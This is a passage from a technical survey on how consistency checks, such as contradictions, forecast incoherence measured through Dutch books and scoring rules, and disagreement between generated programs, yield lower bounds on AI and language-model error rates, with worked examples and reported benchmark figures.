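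The audit lowered the estimated share of contradicted facts from 6.3% to 3.3% (99% confidence interval, 1.6% to 5.0%). Because people examined all 44 flagged facts, this interval reflects only the uncertainty from sampling 700 facts. The researchers call 3.3% a lower bound, since CLAIRE may have missed contradictions. If 2% of the 656 facts it did not flag also contradicted something, the total would be about 5%.

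CLAIRE was far from reliable without human help. On a collection of facts chosen to include many contradictions, it classified 69.3% of the test facts correctly. It scored a contradicted fact higher than an uncontradicted one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The 3.3% is the share of facts that contradict something, not the share that are wrong, because a sampled fact can be the correct one in a contradictory pair. In one confirmed case, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer says Lúcio Costa was 29 in 1936, while Costa's own article gives a birth date in 1902, which would make him about 34.

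Halving the 3.3% would not give a safe minimum for the share of wrong facts either. One wrong birth date could contradict many correct statements about a person's age, and all of them would count as contradicted facts. If each wrong fact conflicts with at most $d$ others, it accounts for at most $d+1$ contradicted facts, including itself, so the share of wrong facts is at least $3.3\%/(d+1)$. This minimum is about 1.7% for $d=1$ and 0.7% for $d=4$.

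Even a confirmed contradiction may contain no error. Among the 331 confirmed cases in the researchers' larger collection, 10.6% came from different definitions or interpretations of the same term, and each statement may be correct under its own definition. The annotators also needed guidelines for rounding, since two statements that give the same population as 4.8 million and 5 million could count as a contradiction or not.

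Answer keys built from Wikipedia inherit these conflicts. Semnani and colleagues found that 7.3% of the claims marked as supported in FEVEROUS, a fact-checking dataset, contradict other material in Wikipedia. A system marked wrong on such a claim may therefore have given an answer that agrees with that other material.

### False-alarm rates in tests of language models

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* contains the largest audit of false alarms in consistency checks on language models. Checks against its 36 rules found violations 18% of the time on average. The researchers examined 967 violations by hand and judged 62% of them real. The false-alarm rate varied greatly between rules and tasks, from 0% to 70% according to *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the same testing tool.

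False alarms were a similar problem in older language software. The researchers collected the false-alarm rates reported in 15 earlier studies, and the highest, 57%, came from a study of machine translation. Terragni concludes that language models have made the problem neither better nor worse.

Multiplying 18% by 62% and dividing by two doesn't give a reliable minimum (5.6%) for the share of the models' answers that were wrong. The researchers audited three violations for each combination of model, task and rule, so the 62% gives a rule that rarely fails as much weight as one that often does. They also applied many rules to the same source texts, so one wrong answer to an original text could explain several violations.

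The most common cause of false alarms was a change to the input that altered its meaning too much or too little. Many of the others came from comparing free-form answers. In question answering, 31% of false alarms arose because the comparison program treated two answers as different when both meant "unknown". Such comparison errors were rare in tasks with a few fixed answers.

Repeating a failed check is a poor substitute for an audit. The researchers ran each failed check ten times in total. Of the real violations, 21% recurred every time, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by faulty changes to the input. It makes sense that these false alarms recurred more often, because an accurate model should keep giving different answers if the two inputs really do mean different things.

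Making the changes more exact can reduce false alarms. Zhou and colleagues start from a problem written in formal logic, apply a law that guarantees an equivalent problem, and only then translate the result into English. For example, "all birds can fly" becomes "anything that cannot fly is not a bird". The translation can still go wrong, so they audited a sample of the reported failures, and they say the results suggest a low rate of false reports.

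### Filtering the questions before the test

A tester can also remove faulty checks before the system under test sees them. In Paleka and colleagues' forecasting study, GPT-4o wrote the related questions. Another language model call then rejected groups that lacked the intended logical structure, such as a question paired with a "negation" whose conditions for a "yes" were not the opposite of its own. GPT-4o also screened the original questions for clarity and precision, and only 242 of more than 500 questions from forecasting websites passed.

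Such a filter can miss a fault if the model that writes the questions and the model that judges them both fail to account for the same possibility, such as the bridge in the example never opening. Instructions for the judge are also hard to write. *SPARTA* (2025) reports that the usual definition of a paraphrase, a different expression of the same meaning, was too broad for reliable automatic judgement.

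In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often a strict filter passes paraphrases that change a question's meaning. GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased test questions and judged whether each paraphrase asked for exactly the same information. A separate program checked that each version followed from the other. People examined about 1,250 of the pairs that passed and agreed that the two questions asked the same thing in 92–98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

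The remaining 2–8% may seem harmless, but faulty pairs are especially likely to fail, so they can make up a much larger share of the violations. If a share $b$ of all checks is faulty, at most $bn$ of the $Vn$ failures are false alarms, which gives a minimum error rate of

$$\frac{V-b}{k}.$$

If 18% of pairs fail, the minimum error rate is 8% when 2% of the pairs are faulty and 5% when 8% are. A better system that fails only 6% of the same pairs might have made no errors, since the faulty 8% could account for every failure. More consistent systems therefore need to be tested on sets with a smaller share of faulty pairs.

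By the same reasoning, faulty checks matter little when failures are much more common than faulty checks. The forecaster that Paleka and colleagues built on o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, failed 52% of negation checks on questions drawn from news articles. Even if a tenth of the question pairs were faulty, about four-fifths of the failures would be real inconsistencies, though random variation between forecasts may explain some of them.

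Faults in generated questions can also hide violations. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an audit of 400 generated paraphrases. Six broke off mid-sentence, which could cause false alarms. Eight questions had "paraphrases" that were identical to one another, so comparing their answers could not reveal sensitivity to wording.

### Can disagreement between programs be a false alarm?

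Valentin and colleagues claim that their method for detecting errors in generated code "never produces false positives". The claim follows from their inequality $I \le 2E$, because if the error $E$ is zero, the incoherence $I$ must be zero too. But the inequality assumes one correct output for each input, and many task descriptions allow several.

Suppose a user asks for a program that returns the most common word in a text, without saying how to handle ties. One program might return the tied word that appears first in the text, and another might return the one that comes first in the alphabet. If a model writes each version half the time, and the two versions give different outputs for 20% of texts, the incoherence is 10%. The inequality gives a minimum error rate of 5%, although every program does what the user asked.

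Valentin and colleagues report no false positives, but their experiments could not have revealed one of this kind. They count any difference from the benchmark's reference program as an error. If two programs give different outputs for a tie, at least one must differ from the reference, so the scoring counts an error even when the description allows both outputs. The researchers acknowledge that some descriptions may be ambiguous and some reference programs incorrect, and they used a hand-verified set of 426 tasks for one of their two benchmarks to limit the problem. Users who need the method because they have no reference program may well write less careful descriptions.

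The inequality still holds for whichever single behaviour the user has in mind. In the word-counting case, it shows that the model's programs can't all handle ties the way a particular user wants, which may be worth knowing. To turn disagreement into a minimum rate of unacceptable outputs, the tester should count two outputs as a violation only if the description rules out accepting both. Or the tester can add a rule for ties to the description and generate the programs again.

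## Minimum error in inconsistent probability forecasts

One day's weather can't prove a 60% forecast of rain wrong, so a tester who wants to calculate the minimum error in probability forecasts needs a definition of error that doesn't depend on matching the outcome.

One way to measure error is to compare each forecast with the *best available probability*, the figure an ideal forecaster would give on the same information. If that figure is 45%, the forecast of 60% is off by 15 percentage points, even if nobody ever learns the ideal figure. The other way is to wait for the outcome, code it as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and square the difference between the forecast and the outcome. The 60% forecast then has an error of 0.16 if it rains and 0.36 if it stays dry. The average of these squared errors across forecasts is the *Brier score*, where lower is better.

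Inconsistent forecasts have a minimum error under both definitions. Forecasts for related events are *coherent* if they fit at least one probability distribution over the possible outcomes. The best available probabilities are coherent because they all come from one distribution, so incoherent forecasts must differ from them by at least the distance to the nearest coherent set of forecasts.

### Bets that profit whatever happens

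A traditional test of coherence treats forecasts as prices. A forecaster who gives an event a 60% chance must be willing to buy or sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. Suppose the forecaster gives 60% to both an event and its opposite. A bettor can sell the forecaster a ticket on each for $1.20 in total and will pay out exactly $1, since one of the two must happen. If the forecasts added up to less than 100%, the bettor would buy both tickets instead.

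*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses these stakes to look for *Dutch books* in the answers of language models. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money for whoever set the prices, whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti showed that forecasts are coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists against them.

The profit depends on the size of the bets, so *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures profit per unit staked, counting a $1 ticket as one unit. The bettor above makes 20 cents on two tickets, or 0.10 per unit.

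To find the largest guaranteed profit for any set of events, they list every outcome that could occur. Let $p_i$ be the forecast for event $i$, and let $\omega_i$ be 1 if the event happens in outcome $\omega$ and 0 otherwise. The bettor chooses a stake $b_i$ on each event, with a negative number for a ticket sold, to maximise the profit in the worst outcome:

$$\max_{b}\ \min_{\omega}\ \sum_{i} b_i(\omega_i-p_i), \qquad \text{where } \sum_i |b_i|\le 1.$$

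This is a *linear program*, which computers can solve efficiently. Its optimal value is the largest amount by which at least one forecast must differ from any coherent set of probabilities.

If a coherent set of probabilities $q_i$ were correct, the bettor would make $\sum_i b_i(q_i-p_i)$ on average. This average is at least the guaranteed profit, and because the stakes add up to at most one, it is at most the largest of the differences $|q_i-p_i|$. Every coherent set, including the best available probabilities, must therefore differ from at least one forecast by at least the guaranteed profit. Andrews and Sarkar use the minimax theorem, a standard result, to show that for some coherent set the largest difference exactly equals the guaranteed profit, so no larger minimum error follows from the forecasts alone.

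In their example, a language model forecasts a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in units of its recent volatility. The model assigns a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities should add up to the third but fall short by 0.0334. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sell a third of a ticket on the wide one. The payouts cancel, leaving a profit of 0.0334/3, or about 0.011.

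The forecasts become coherent if each of the narrow ranges gains 0.011 and the wide range loses 0.011. At least one forecast is therefore off by 1.1 percentage points or more. All three may be off by that much, or just one may be off by 3.3 points. Rounding can't explain the gap, because the model reported four decimal places, and rounding at that level creates a profit of at most 0.00005.

As with chess evaluations, a tester can turn these deviations into a minimum error rate by choosing a threshold. Suppose a negation check covers 1,000 separate pairs of forecasts, and the two probabilities add up to less than 90% or more than 110% in 300 of them. At least one forecast in each of those 300 pairs must be off by more than five points, so at least 15% of the 2,000 forecasts are off by that much.

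### Checking all the events together

Checking forecasts in pairs can miss an inconsistency among three or more. If a model gives 38% to each of three mutually exclusive labels for a text, no two of the forecasts conflict, but together they add up to 114%, so at least one is off by 4.7 points or more. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, cites an audit of Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, in which the probabilities of three such labels added up to 114% on average.

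Andrews and Sarkar's linear program uses every logical relation among the chosen events at once. Adding events can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it, since the bettor can ignore the new ones. Two systems can therefore be compared on this measure only if they forecast the same events.

The size of a guaranteed loss also depends on the unit used to measure it. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) measures the loss as a share of initial wealth. It considers bets made over time against a system whose present forecasts differ from the average of the forecasts it would make after learning more. If these two probability distributions differ by at most $D$ on any event, the largest guaranteed loss is $D/(1+D)$. A difference of 0.25 therefore gives a loss of 20% of initial wealth, which isn't comparable with a profit of 0.20 per unit staked.

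### The guaranteed improvement in squared error

De Finetti also found a coherence test that involves no betting. Forecasts are incoherent exactly when some coherent set of forecasts has a lower total squared error in every possible outcome. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) describes this test as equivalent to the one with bets.

If a forecaster gives A and not-A a probability of 0.6 each and A happens, the total squared error is $(1-0.6)^2+(0-0.6)^2=0.52$. The total is the same if A does not happen. The nearest coherent forecasts, 0.5 and 0.5, have a total squared error of 0.50 in both cases. The improvement of 0.02 equals the squared distance between the two pairs of forecasts, $0.1^2+0.1^2$.

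The reason is geometric. If we plot the forecast for A on one axis and the forecast for not-A on the other, the possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts form the straight line between them. The point (0.6, 0.6) lies off that line, and moving it perpendicularly onto the line brings it closer to both ends. With more events, the coherent forecasts are all the weighted averages of the possible outcomes. Moving an incoherent forecast to the nearest coherent one reduces its squared distance to every outcome by at least the squared length of the move.

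In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) prove the same result for every continuous *proper scoring rule*. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Squared error is proper. Someone who believes an event has a 60% chance expects a squared error of 0.24 after reporting 0.60, but 0.2425 after reporting 0.65. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not proper, because reporting 0.65 instead of 0.60 lowers the expected error from 0.48 to 0.47. The guarantee also fails for that score. Forecasts of 0.6 for an event and 0.6 for its negation have a total difference of 1 whether or not the event happens, and so do forecasts of 0.5 and 0.5.

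Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, notes that later work extended the theorem to scores that are not simple sums over events. He also replaces continuity with a weaker condition.

If a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 to both an event and its negation, a tester knows before the outcome that the squared errors will sum to 0.52, for an average Brier score of 0.26. Most of that score is not evidence of a mistake, because a coherent forecaster who answers 0.5 to both scores 0.25. Incoherence accounts for only the remaining 0.01.

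The two definitions of error are closely related here. If the best available probability of an event is $t$ and the forecast is $p$, the expected squared error is

$$t(1-p)^2+(1-t)p^2=(p-t)^2+t(1-t).$$

The term $t(1-t)$ is the uncertainty that remains even for an ideal forecaster, and $(p-t)^2$ is the error the forecaster adds. Since the best available probabilities are coherent, these added errors must total at least the squared distance from the forecasts to the nearest coherent set of probabilities. For forecasts of 0.6 and 0.6, the forecaster's expected total squared error is therefore at least 0.02 above the ideal forecaster's.

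### The improvement does not show which forecast was wrong

Changing 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.5 always lowers the total error, but it makes one of the forecasts worse.

| Squared error, before → after | If A happens | If A does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for A | 0.16 → 0.25 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
| Forecast for not-A | 0.36 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.25 |
| Total | 0.52 → 0.50 | 0.52 → 0.50 |

If A happens, the forecast for A loses 0.09 and the forecast for not-A gains 0.11. If A does not happen, the forecast for A gains 0.11 and the forecast for not-A loses 0.09. The guarantee therefore applies only to the two forecasts together.

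The size of each change also doesn't measure how wrong each forecast was. If the best available probability of A is 0.6, the forecast for A was exactly right and the forecast for not-A was 0.2 too high. Moving both to 0.5 makes the first 0.1 too low and the second only 0.1 too high. The total squared distance from the best available probabilities still falls from 0.04 to 0.02, because the squared error rises by 0.01 for A and falls by 0.03 for not-A.

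Sometimes both forecasts improve. In the World Cup example, the forecasts were 50% for Argentina winning the tournament and 40% for it surviving the group stage, and the nearest coherent forecasts are 45% for each. Argentina survived the group stage but lost the final, so both changes were in the right direction and would have reduced the total squared error from 0.61 to 0.505. If Argentina had won the tournament or gone out in the group stage, one forecast would have improved and the other worsened, and the total squared error would have fallen by only 0.005.

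### Incoherent forecasts can be calibrated

Forecasters often want their probabilities to be *calibrated*, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Calibration is easy to confuse with closeness to the best available probabilities, and incoherent forecasts can sometimes be calibrated.

Kato gives the example of an event A that happens half the time. A system forecasts A perfectly, answering 1 when it will happen and 0 when it won't, but always answers 0.5 for not-A. Each kind of answer matches the observed frequencies. Yet the two answers always add up to 1.5 or 0.5 instead of 1, and they must move by an average of 0.25 each to become coherent.

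A violation still proves an error here, because the answers about A show that better information was available. Given that information, the probability of not-A was always 0 or 1, so 0.5 was a poor forecast. But the violation does not prove that the system was miscalibrated on either question.

Kato distinguishes *marginal* from *joint* calibration. Marginal calibration compares each answer with how often its event happens when the system gives that answer, while joint calibration makes this comparison separately for every combination of answers. The joint error is always at least the average distance to the nearest coherent set, but the marginal error can be smaller. In a second example, the answers for A and not-A are (0, 0.5), (1, 0.5), (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25), each a quarter of the time. The average distance, and so the minimum joint error, is 3/16, but the minimum marginal error is only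 1/16.

That 1/16 comes from the last two combinations. The system assigns 0.75 to not-A only when it assigns 0 to A. If the 0 is right, not-A always happens in those cases and the 0.75 should have been 1. If the 0.75 is right, A happens in some of the cases where the system assigned it 0. At least one answer is therefore miscalibrated, but the answers alone don't show which.

The exact minimum for marginal error is also very sensitive to tiny changes in the answers. In one of Kato's examples, such a change raises it from zero to above 0.25, and rounding to two decimal places brings it back to zero. Kato therefore derives a lower but more stable minimum. In tests of four predictors on two datasets, all seven minimums in the main analysis were between 0.029 and 0.194. A minimum of zero would have shown only that the answers were consistent with calibration.

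### The arbitrage metric

Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its opposite add up to 1.10, and forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.90, so both pairs miss 1 by 0.10. The guaranteed profit per unit staked is the same for both pairs, as are most of the measures that Fluri and colleagues used. Paleka and colleagues consider this counter-intuitive in many applications. In the second pair, the chance that the event won't happen is 11% according to one answer and 1% according to the other, which would matter greatly to an insurer.

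Their *arbitrage metric* gives more weight to such cases. It is the largest profit a bettor can guarantee against a *logarithmic market maker*, a trader who changes the price as the bettor buys or sells. A bettor who moves the price of an event from $p$ to $p'$ gets $\log(p'/p)$ if the event happens and $\log\frac{1-p'}{1-p}$ if it does not, using natural logarithms. The changing price limits the profit; if the price were fixed, the bettor could repeat a profitable trade forever.

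With forecasts of 0.6 and 0.6, the bettor moves both prices to 0.5. Whichever event happens, the bettor loses $\log(0.6/0.5)$, or 0.182, on that one and gains $\log(0.5/0.4)$, or 0.223, on the other. The guaranteed profit is 0.041. For any forecasts $a$ and $b$ of an event and its opposite, the metric is

$$-2\log\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)b}\right).$$

Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the metric is at least 0.01. They chose this threshold to match forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, which give 0.0102.

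The metric is the logarithmic counterpart of the guaranteed improvement in squared error. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, restate Predd and colleagues' theorem in a form that covers both scores. The guaranteed gain is at least the distance to the nearest coherent set, provided that the measure of distance matches the scoring rule. For an event and its opposite, the squared-error gain is $(a+b-1)^2/2$, which depends only on the gap. For small gaps, they show that the logarithmic distance is approximately

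$$\frac{(a+b-1)^2}{(1-a+b)(1+a-b)}.$$

The denominator is close to 1 when both forecasts are near 0.5 and shrinks as one forecast approaches 0 and the other approaches 1. The same gap therefore has more weight when the forecasts are extreme.

### Allowing for random variation

A language model may answer 48% on one run and 50% on the next. Paleka and colleagues don't think such a small difference should count as a failure, so they also propose a *frequentist metric*, which compares inconsistency with the variation expected from random sampling.

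They imagine a forecaster with an accurate simulator of the world. For each question, it runs 400 new simulations and reports the share in which the event happens. Its answers about an event and its opposite would rarely add up to exactly one, because they come from separate simulations. For this pair of questions, the metric is

$$\frac{|a+b-1|}{\sqrt{a(1-a)+b(1-b)+0.001}}.$$

The 0.001 prevents division by zero when both forecasts are certain. A check fails if the result exceeds 0.129, a limit the imagined forecaster would stay within about 99% of the time. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.59 score 0.128 and just pass.

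The 400 simulations set how strict the test is, but they don't estimate how much any real system varies. A system that varies more than the imagined forecaster will fail more often. One that gives the same answers every time can pass despite a small, permanent inconsistency. In the model that Andrews and Sarkar studied most closely, 95% of answers were identical across five runs, so randomness explained little of its incoherence.

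The table compares the measures on five pairs of forecasts for an event and its opposite. The profit-per-unit column also gives the smallest possible value of the larger deviation.

| Forecasts | Profit per unit | Squared-error gain | Arbitrage metric (fails at 0.01) | Frequentist metric (fails above 0.129) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.014 |
| 1.00 and 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 0.0101 | 0.096 |
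| 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0102 | 0.143 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.057 | 0.303 |
| 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.041 | 0.288 |

Forecasts of 0.6 for an event and 0.6 for its opposite are the worst pair by profit per unit and squared error, but 0.89 and 0.01 are worse by the other two metrics. The arbitrage metric is the most sensitive to extreme forecasts. Forecasts of 100% for an event and 1% for its opposite fail the arbitrage check, while the same one-point gap around 50% scores a hundredth as much.

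A failed negation check on the arbitrage metric may involve a gap of only one percentage point, so it proves only that at least one of the two forecasts is off by about half a point or more. For the forecaster built on o1-mini, the 52% failure rate therefore means that at least 26% of its forecasts were off by about half a point or more, if every pair was a true negation. Showing errors of five points would require the sizes of the gaps. A pass does not mean that the forecasts are accurate to within half a point, since a gap of almost ten points can pass when both forecasts are near 0.5.

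### Tests based on axioms of rational choice

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) applies the same approach to choices as well as forecasts. It starts from *representation theorems*, which state that some well-defined objective would explain a system's behaviour if and only if the behaviour satisfies certain axioms. De Finetti's theorem is an example, with a probability distribution in place of an objective. Any violation of the axioms rules out every such explanation. If there are no violations, the system could have been following one, so no further test of the same answers can show that it was irrational in this sense. A tester who checks only a few chosen rules can't draw that conclusion when the system passes.

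Andrews applies a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat to choices between goods. Suppose a system has $10 to spend on apples and pears. When apples cost $1 and pears $2, it buys two apples and four pears. When the prices are reversed, it buys four apples and two pears. Each time, the other combination would have cost only $8, so the system passed up that combination plus $2 worth of extra fruit. No fixed preferences under which more fruit is better can explain both purchases.

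The size of the violation depends on how much money the system could have saved. To compute Afriat's efficiency index, we count an alternative as affordable only if it costs no more than a given share of the budget. The index is the largest share at which the contradiction disappears. Here the alternatives cost 80% of the budget, so the index is 0.8, and Andrews would score the violation as 0.2. Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong (2023) gave GPT-3.5 budget tasks of this kind, and its average index was above 0.997 in all four domains. But Andrews notes that they used only two goods and relatively few budgets, and tests with more of both might expose more violations.

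A third theorem, by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, covers beliefs and preferences together. It gives a test for whether one probability distribution and one attitude to money could explain all of a system's choices among investments whose payoffs depend on an uncertain event.

These tests don't measure how far a choice is from the right one, because they don't specify the right preferences. If the correct choices would all serve one fixed set of preferences, a violation proves that at least one choice was wrong, but the efficiency index is not a lower bound on the harm done. Andrews also recommends giving the system the same role throughout a test, since a model asked to act as a cautious pensioner and then as a trader can't be expected to choose consistently.

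Some of the axioms are open to dispute. Under Echenique and Saito's theorem, a preference for known risks over unknown ones is a violation, but some people might want an AI system to have that preference. If they are right, the recorded violation is a false alarm. Andrews suggests using weaker axioms that permit this preference.

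## Errors that pass the checks

A minimum error rate includes only the errors that the checks expose. To learn how many errors the checks miss, researchers use questions with known answers and sort the system's answers by whether each one is right and whether it passed the checks.

In the earlier example of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and their negations, 180 pairs were violations and 820 passed. Suppose an answer key shows that the system got both answers wrong in 50 of the pairs that passed. The 2,000 answers then divide as follows.

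| | In a failed check | In a passed check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 180 | 100 | 280 |
| Right | 180 | 1,540 | 1,720 |
| Total | 360 | 1,640 | 2,000 |

The 100 wrong answers that passed are the hidden errors. The *share of errors flagged* is 180/280, or 64%, and is the main figure for someone looking for faults. The *error rate among answers that pass* is 100/1,640, or about 6%, compared with 14% for all answers. It matters to someone who will rely on the answers that pass.

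Without the answer key, the tester couldn't tell how many of the 1,640 answers that passed were wrong. For pairs like these, the share of errors flagged equals the minimum error rate divided by the true rate (9%/14%), so the larger that share, the closer the minimum is to the true rate.

Many methods produce a graded score, such as the share of repeated answers that agree, instead of a pass or a fail. The usual measure of how well a score ranks single answers is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has a better score than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means that every right answer scores better than every wrong one, and 0.5 means that the score ranks answers no better than chance. Below 0.5, wrong answers tend to look more consistent than right ones.

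A pass-fail check also has an AUROC. In the table, 90% of right answers pass and 64% of wrong answers fail. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one passes and the wrong one fails 58% of the time, and the two tie 39% of the time. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of about 0.77.

### How wrong answers pass

One piece of false information can produce many answers that agree. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) gives an example from a medical test in which two versions of Meta's Llama 3 model made the same mistake when choosing a drug for a pregnant woman. When the researchers shuffled the answer options, one version changed its answer, but the other kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. An ordinary test would count one error for each model, but the consistency check catches only the error of the model that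 changed its answer.

A language model can also produce this kind of agreement as it writes. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes *snowballing*, in which a model makes an error and then makes further errors that fit the first one. Asking related questions in one conversation makes this more likely, because the model's earlier answers are part of the text it continues. Asking each question in a new conversation removes that risk, but doesn't remove false information that the model learned in training.

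Errors can also cancel out. Suppose a model reads a company's accounts and reports sales of $3 million in Europe and $5 million in Asia, when the true figures are the other way round. Both answers are wrong, but they add up to the correct total of $8 million. If the rule requires two answers to be equal, errors cancel when they have the same size and direction. A chess engine that overvalues knights will misjudge a position and its mirror image by the same amount, so comparing the two evaluations can't expose the fault.

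Finally, a check may never reach the faulty part. Suppose a model writes two programs that identify leap years. One correctly excludes 1900, while the other treats every fourth year as a leap year. The programs agree on every year from 1901 to 2099, so a tester who tries only recent years will see no disagreement.

More varied inputs would expose the leap-year fault, and a different rule might expose the swapped sales figures. Errors that come from one piece of false information are harder to catch, because the tester needs a question that the model answers without relying on that information.

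### Disagreement between generated programs

Valentin and colleagues measured how many faults they could find by comparing a model's programs with one another. They tested 16 language models, the newest from May 2025, on the 164 Python programming tasks in HumanEval, which OpenAI published in 2021, and on 426 tasks from MBPP, a crowd-sourced Python collection that Google published in 2022.

For each task, the researchers used ten programs and 1,000 generated inputs to measure incoherence, which is how often two programs' outputs differ. To measure the error, they also generated 1,000 inputs and compared a randomly chosen program with the benchmark's reference program on each one. They counted a task as faulty if any output differed from the reference, and as flagged if any two programs gave different outputs for the same input. The table gives averages over the 16 models.

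| | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 10.5% | 30.1% |
| Minimum error rate (half the mean incoherence) | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| Share of faulty tasks flagged | 66% | 69% |
| Mean error among unflagged tasks | 4.7% | 18.7% |

Disagreement flagged about two-thirds of the faulty tasks. On HumanEval, programs for unflagged tasks gave wrong outputs less than half as often as programs for all tasks, but on MBPP the rate fell only from 30% to 19%. Some of the remaining wrong outputs on MBPP may be acceptable, since the scoring counts any difference from the reference program as an error.

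The minimum error rate on MBPP is 6.0%, only a fifth of the true rate. Correcting for comparisons where the random choice picked the same program twice would raise it only to 6.7%.

Disagreement can flag two-thirds of the faulty tasks yet prove only a small part of the error. One mismatch in 1,000 comparisons is enough to flag a task, while the minimum error rate that disagreement proves depends on how often mismatches occur. Suppose nine of the ten programs for a task share a fault that gives the same wrong output on every input. The task will almost certainly be flagged, and its error rate is 90%. But two randomly chosen programs disagree only 18% of the time, which proves only that the error rate is at least 9%.

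The averages also don't show the large differences between models. An extended version of the paper by Valentin and colleagues lists these differences for 16 models, five of which appear here.

| Model | Benchmark | Mean error | Minimum error rate | Faulty tasks flagged | Mean error among unflagged tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | HumanEval | 21.4% | 9.8% | 92% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o | HumanEval | 9.3% | 2.4% | 70% | 4.6% |
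| DeepSeek-Coder R1 | HumanEval | 7.2% | 1.8% | 75% | 1.8% |
| Claude 4 Opus | HumanEval | 6.3% | 0.3% | 30% | 6.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | HumanEval | 6.1% | 0.4% | 28% | 5.3% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | MBPP | 40.2% | 14.9% | 94% | 15.4% |
| GPT-4o | MBPP | 27.7% | 5.6% | 72% | 16.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder R1 | MBPP | 22.9% | 4.1% | 65% | 16.4% |
| Claude 4 Opus | MBPP | 27.2% | 2.9% | 48% | 21.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | MBPP | 26.9% | 2.3% | 40% | 21.5% |

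For Claude 4 Opus on HumanEval, a lack of disagreement was almost no evidence of correctness, since the error rate was 6.0% on unflagged tasks and 6.3% overall. LLaMA 3 8B, a small model from Meta, made more than three times as many errors overall, but its programs for unflagged tasks were more accurate than those of Claude 4 Opus. LLaMA's programs vary so much that probably only the easier tasks go unflagged.

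The share of a model's faults that disagreement exposes depends on whether its programs go wrong in the same way each time, not on how accurate the model is. DeepSeek-Coder R1 was almost as accurate on HumanEval as the two Claude models, yet disagreement flagged 75% of its faulty tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had nearly twice their error rate, at 11.7%, and disagreement flagged only 41% of its faulty tasks.

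The researchers also tested whether tasks with more disagreement had more error. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the tasks in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.69 on HumanEval and 0.56 on MBPP. On HumanEval, it ranged from 0.40 for Claude 4 Opus to 0.89 for LLaMA 3 8B.

Disagreement was more reliable for ranking whole models than for ranking single tasks. The researchers ranked the 16 models by the share of tasks with any error, and again by the share with any disagreement. The rank correlation was 0.94 on HumanEval and 0.92 on MBPP. They conclude that measuring disagreement can reliably replace an evaluation against correct programs.

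That conclusion depends on how we measure error. If we instead rank the models by mean error and by mean incoherence, using the figures in the extended version, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.88 on HumanEval but only 0.57 on MBPP. For example, LLaMA 4 Maverick has the third-lowest mean incoherence on MBPP, but ten other models have a lower mean error. Even if incoherence ranked the models perfectly, we still wouldn't know their error rates.

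### More programs and more variation

Valentin and colleagues varied the number of programs per task for GPT-4o.

| Programs per task | Faulty tasks flagged, HumanEval | Faulty tasks flagged, MBPP | Cost on MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 40% | $1.76 |
| 5 | 58% | 64% | $4.40 |
| 10 | 70% | 72% | $8.81 |
| 25 | 83% | 77% | $22.03 |
| 50 | 82% | 81% | $43.95 |

Increasing the number of programs from two to ten added more than 30 percentage points on both benchmarks, while a further increase to fifty added about ten points and took five times as much computation.

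One would expect diminishing returns if some faults occur in almost every program. Suppose 95% of the programs that a model writes for a task share a fault. Ten programs will all have the fault, and therefore agree, about 60% of the time. Fifty will all have it only 8% of the time. If the model always makes the mistake, more programs won't reveal it.

The rates in the table don't all cover the same tasks, because sampling more programs can reveal faults in tasks that looked correct with fewer. Small differences may also be random. The researchers report two results for GPT-4o at their default settings, which differ by one point on MBPP and more than two on HumanEval.

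Raising a model's *temperature* setting makes it choose less likely words more often, which also increases disagreement. At a temperature of 0.2, disagreement flagged 54% of GPT-4o's faulty tasks on MBPP and 56% on HumanEval. At 1.0, it flagged 81% and 76%.

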